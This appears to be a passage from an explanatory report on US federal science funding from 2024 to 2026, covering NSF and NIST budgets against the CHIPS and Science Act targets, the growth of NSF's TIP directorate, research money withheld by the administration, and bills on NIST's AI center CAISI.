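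NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute's job was to test advanced models and research AI safety. It had a weaker basis than NIST's statutory duties, because a later president can revoke an executive order.

Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two other senators asked appropriators for $10 million to start the institute. The 2024 spending law provided "up to $10 million", which Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* called a strong down payment. But NIST had to take the money from the $857 million for its laboratory programs, which Congress had just cut by $33 million. The Computing Research Association's *FY24 Budget Update* (2024) called the $10 million "fairly cold comfort".

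The testbeds that the 2022 Act had made optional also depended on this account for funding. In its 2024 request, NIST asked for $20 million more for research on AI, quantum science, biotechnology and communications, partly to establish AI testbeds, but Congress cut funding for the laboratory programs.

### Staff and buildings

NIST was taking on this work in poor facilities. Employees and officials told the Washington Post about black mold, leaks, repeated blackouts and minimal staff, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. NIST put its maintenance backlog at over $1 billion, yet Congress cut NIST's facilities budget from $130 million to $88 million in 2024. A National Academies report had endorsed a construction and maintenance budget more than three times as large, lasting over a decade.

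Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, told a House Science Committee hearing in May 2024 that the agency had responded to its budget cut by freezing hiring, reducing its number of students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaling back some programs, according to Taylor's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). It had so far protected its existing workforce. When Lofgren asked about a further 6 percent cut that House Republicans had proposed, Locascio replied that NIST would have to consider staff reductions, according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024).

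Lucas praised NIST's AI work at the hearing but worried that its additional responsibilities would distract it from its core programs. He had co-sponsored the 2021 bill that added many of those responsibilities.

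## Flat budgets and a growing technology directorate, 2025 to December 2026

Congress never finished its regular spending laws for fiscal year 2025. In March 2025 it instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded mostly at the previous year's level, for the rest of the fiscal year. NSF again received $9.06 billion and NIST $1.16 billion, while the Act's targets kept rising. The 6 percent cut that had worried Locascio did not happen.

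NSF could not use $234 million that Congress had labeled as emergency spending for research facilities. President Donald Trump canceled the money after deciding that the needs were not emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

### The 2026 budget

For 2026, Trump asked Congress to cut NSF by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion. His request named AI, quantum science and TIP as priorities, but NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* would have cut TIP from $618 million to $350 million and the computing directorate by 65 percent.

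Congress rejected these cuts in January 2026 and gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than in 2025 and about half of the $17.8 billion that the Act authorized. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, shows that STEM education fell from $1,172 million to $938 million and agency operations from $448 million to $355 million, while the research account stayed the same.

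NIST's budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but $663 million of the new total was earmarks, more than twice as much as in 2024. Its laboratory account rose to $1.249 billion, $50 million above its authorization, but excluding earmarks it fell by $13 million.

The table shows the budgets in millions of dollars, without NIST's earmarks. The figures for 2027 are proposals.

| | Fiscal year | Authorized | Provided or proposed | Shortfall |
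| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF | 2025 | 16,707 | 9,060 | 46% |
| NSF | 2026 | 17,832 | 8,750 | 51% |
| NSF | 2027, president's request | 18,919 | 3,963 | 79% |
| NSF | 2027, House bill | 18,919 | about 7,000 | 63% |
| NIST | 2025 | 2,040 | 1,157 | 43% |
| NIST | 2026 | 2,158 | 1,184 | 45% |
| NIST | 2027, president's request | 2,283 | 854 | 63% |
| NIST laboratory account | 2025 | 1,121 | 857 | 24% |
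| NIST laboratory account | 2026 | 1,199 | 844 | 30% |
| NIST laboratory account | 2027, president's request | 1,283 | 729 | 43% |

### The fight over 2027

Trump's budget request for 2027, released in April 2026, again proposed to cut NSF by more than half. NSF estimated that under that budget it would fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. It planned to spend $655 million on AI across the agency, which was about a sixth of the proposed budget but less than it had planned for 2025.

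The request would cut NIST's total funding by 54 percent, but two-thirds of that cut comes from removing earmarks. Excluding earmarks, the cut is 28 percent for the agency and 14 percent for its laboratory account. Most of the remaining cut comes from ending a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers.

House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut to NSF. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, published on 12 November, proposed a modest increase (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Even the Senate's version would leave NSF at roughly half its authorization.

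The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which accompanies the draft, lists AI among the fields the committee wants NSF and NIST to support. The committee also promises "targeted investments" in NSF that include TIP's programs. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October. Congress has until 11 December to pass a full-year law or another continuing resolution.

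### TIP's growth inside a flat account

NSF's research account received $7,176.5 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, but NSF divided the money very differently in 2026.

In *IMHO*, Joel Widder (2026) compared 2024 with NSF's current spending plan for 2026. Widder, who says he has spent his career making the case for NSF, found that TIP grew by 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six discipline-based directorates together lost $860 million, or 16 percent.

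The 2024 figures in this comparison match NSF's budget tables, which list $617.9 million for TIP and about $5.38 billion for the six directorates. The 2026 figures depend on the spending plan, probably the one NSF sent to the White House budget office on 12 June 2026. OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, a copy of one of that office's spending approvals, mentions a plan of that date. Widder's numbers also have some independent support. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026) reported a $200 million cut to biology, close to the $213 million that Widder's percentage implies.

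The table combines NSF's 2024 figures with Widder's percentages. Widder's summary gives no separate percentages for computing or for mathematics and physical sciences, so their combined loss is the remainder of the $860 million.

| Directorate | 2024, $ million | Change by 2026 | Change, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | 290 | −40% | −116 |
| Biology | 790 | −27% | −213 |
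| Geosciences, without polar programs | 1,017 | −22% | −224 |
| Engineering | 741 | −17% | −126 |
| Computing, and mathematics and physical sciences | 2,544 | about −7% | about −180 |
| All six | 5,382 | −16% | −860 |
| TIP | 618 | +46% | +283 |

Computer science therefore did better than most fields, though the computing directorate still lost money in a year when AI was an official priority.

Congress had tried to prevent losses of this size. In its spending agreement for 2026, it told NSF to divide the money equitably and specified that "No [NSF] directorate shall receive more than a 5 percent reduction" from its 2024 level. According to Widder, all six directorates are more than 5 percent below their 2024 levels.

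It is less clear that NSF broke the law. Congress usually puts such instructions in a statement that accompanies the spending law. Agencies normally follow these statements, but the statements do not have the force of law. The spending law lets NSF decide how to divide the research account, as AERA's *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies* notes.

On 18 June, five months after Congress passed the budget, the head of a unit in NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate told program managers in a memo that the unit had lost 30 percent of its $260 million budget. The unit head asked them to pull back award recommendations already in the queue and not to tell researchers.

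### X-Labs

Unnamed sources told *Science* magazine they suspected NSF was cutting research programs to support X-Labs, a TIP initiative announced in May 2026. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026) reported that NSF planned to choose perhaps half a dozen teams and pay each up to $300 million over six years.

X-Labs are meant to be independent research organizations that build "platform technologies" for other researchers and companies to use. A later round invited proposals on AI for physical systems. NSF signs "other transaction" agreements instead of making ordinary grants, and pays teams as they reach agreed milestones. The 2022 Act gave TIP this kind of flexibility, so X-Labs are close to what the directorate's supporters wanted. But Congress did not provide for them in the 2026 budget.

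NSF also launched them without its governing board. Trump had dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board in April, and their seats were still empty in July. The board's duties include approving major NSF awards. Julia Phillips, a former member, told *Science* that the change of direction showed "a total lack of understanding of how science is done".

X-Labs probably does not account for most of the missing research money. Six teams funded at the maximum rate would cost $300 million a year, about the same as TIP's gain but far less than the $1 billion or more that NSF was rumored to be withholding. NSF has also described the initiative as an investment of "up to" $1.5 billion over a decade, which would average at most $150 million a year.

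### The withheld research money

In August, Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) instead reported that NSF was withholding $1 billion for a special White House project. 文's Chinese-language summary of that article, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (2026), says NSF had put the money in a central account that its core grant programs could not use. An NSF employee who asked not to be named said most of the money was for the "Grand Research Challenges", which support fields such as advanced materials and AI.

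On 2 October, the New York Times put the amount withheld at $1.4 billion, about one-fifth of NSF's main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). NSF did not directly answer Nature's questions about the withholding. Neal Lane, who led NSF under President Clinton, called withholding so much money in one year unprecedented.

Adding the $1.4 billion to the six directorates' $860 million loss would probably count some money twice. Some of the withheld money may also end up in AI research.

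NSF may still have the withheld money. It can spend its research appropriation over two years, and Quinn (2026) confirmed in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that it did not have to return unspent money to the Treasury in September. The spending approval on OpenOMB lists $1.7 billion of research money carried over on 1 October. If that is October 2026, as the reference to the June plan suggests, NSF still had most of the withheld money at the start of the new fiscal year.

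The delay still left researchers with fewer new awards. Nature expected about 6,100 in 2026, 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024. The social sciences directorate had made 84 awards by August, about 11 percent of its usual number, and most were in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making.

The number of awards fell more sharply than spending because NSF had also begun paying for most grants in full at the start instead of year by year, which leaves less money for new awards even when total spending is unchanged. By mid-September NSF had committed $6.3 billion, down 22 percent from $8.1 billion a year earlier.

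That undercuts the defense House Science Committee Republicans made at a June hearing, where they called NSF's total funding "very commensurate" with earlier years (Zhang, 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*). NSF responded that it was investing in basic research and favoring longer, larger awards. In August it also invited proposals for over $1.5 billion in foundational research.

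Zoe Lofgren accused the administration of acting without Congress's authorization. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (2026) said NSF would move money from programs Congress had approved to "White House pet projects".

### Did basic research pay for TIP?

Widder argues that Congress presented TIP as an addition to NSF, but that it ended up taking money from the older directorates. Widder is partly right. The account did not grow, so every extra dollar for TIP had to come from somewhere else, and the six older directorates lost the most.

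But TIP's $283 million gain accounts for only a third of what the six directorates lost. Widder also says this, and attributes most of the rest to polar programs, mission support and Integrative Activities, a budget line for work that crosses directorates. If NSF had kept TIP at $618 million and given the difference to the six, they would still have lost about $577 million, or 11 percent, which is more than twice the reduction Congress allowed.

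Starting from 2024 also makes TIP's growth look larger, because TIP lost its one-time supplement that year. Its 2026 budget is only 3 percent above what it received in 2023. Widder's longer comparison avoids this problem by starting in 2021. Since then, the programs that now make up TIP have grown 144 percent, while the six directorates have shrunk 17 percent before adjusting for inflation.

NSF officials said in 2023 that TIP's money would flow back to the other directorates. Directorate budgets can't show whether it did, because they record which part of NSF manages the money, not who receives it. A university computer scientist could well win a TIP award. But 41 percent of TIP's 2025 budget went to small businesses by law, and X-Labs agreements are for independent teams. With new awards also near a 40-year low, it seems unlikely that much of TIP's increase reached the ordinary grant programs.

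ITIF argues the opposite, that TIP itself is underfunded and needs at least $1 billion a year. TIP's $901 million is a little below that and 24 percent of the $3.8 billion that the Act authorized for 2026. Both complaints can be true because Congress created the directorate on the assumption that NSF's budget would double, and then left the budget flat.

The 2021 House bill's funding condition would have ruled this out. In 2026 the rest of NSF received about $7.8 billion, below the 2021 level even without adjusting for inflation.

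TIP may not keep its gains either. The 2027 budget request would cut it by 43 percent, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026).

### NIST's AI center

The Trump administration kept NIST's AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. For 2026 Congress gave it "up to" $10 million, the same ceiling as in 2024.

The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI positions at NIST. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would support published evaluations of the most advanced models and promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

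The request would raise NIST's total AI budget from $56 million to $73 million, less than the $94 million that the 2020 AI law authorized for 2025. In the same part of the laboratory account, it would cut quantum science from $90 million to $62 million and biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million. NIST's AI funding would grow while its laboratory budget shrank, much as TIP grew while NSF's research account stayed flat.

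### The June 2026 bills

CAISI still has no statute of its own. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also wanted a larger sum but did not want the argument to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

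The committee also voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. NSF's pilot, which began in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Obernolte argued that without it, advanced AI research might happen only inside large companies.

Several of the other bills would build on NIST's duties under the 2022 Act. They would have NIST:

- run a voluntary program to track flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems
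- develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models
- support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content
- write voluntary guidelines on making federal data easier to use for training AI

For NSF, the committee approved bills on AI education and on training people to build trustworthy AI systems. It approved most of the bills unanimously. One Republican opposed the bill on AI literacy in schools, and another opposed a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use.

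None of these votes provides money, and the bills still need to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader bill that would combine the provisions on CAISI and the research resource with rules for the most advanced models and limits on state AI laws. This could give the CAISI provisions another route through Congress, but it would tie them to a more controversial proposal. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

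### The authorizations that are running out

The sums authorized specifically for NIST's AI work lapsed at the end of fiscal year 2025. The Act's targets for NSF, TIP and NIST end with fiscal year 2027, on 30 September 2027. NIST's authority to hire 15 experts on special terms ends a few weeks before that.

TIP has no end date, and Congress can keep funding both agencies without new targets, as it already does for NIST's AI work. Widder still wants Congress to reauthorize NSF before the Act's authorities lapse. He argues that each authorization since 2007 has given the agency new duties whether or not Congress then funded them, so a new law with higher targets could again leave NSF with unfunded duties unless Congress also reduces the duties or provides the money.
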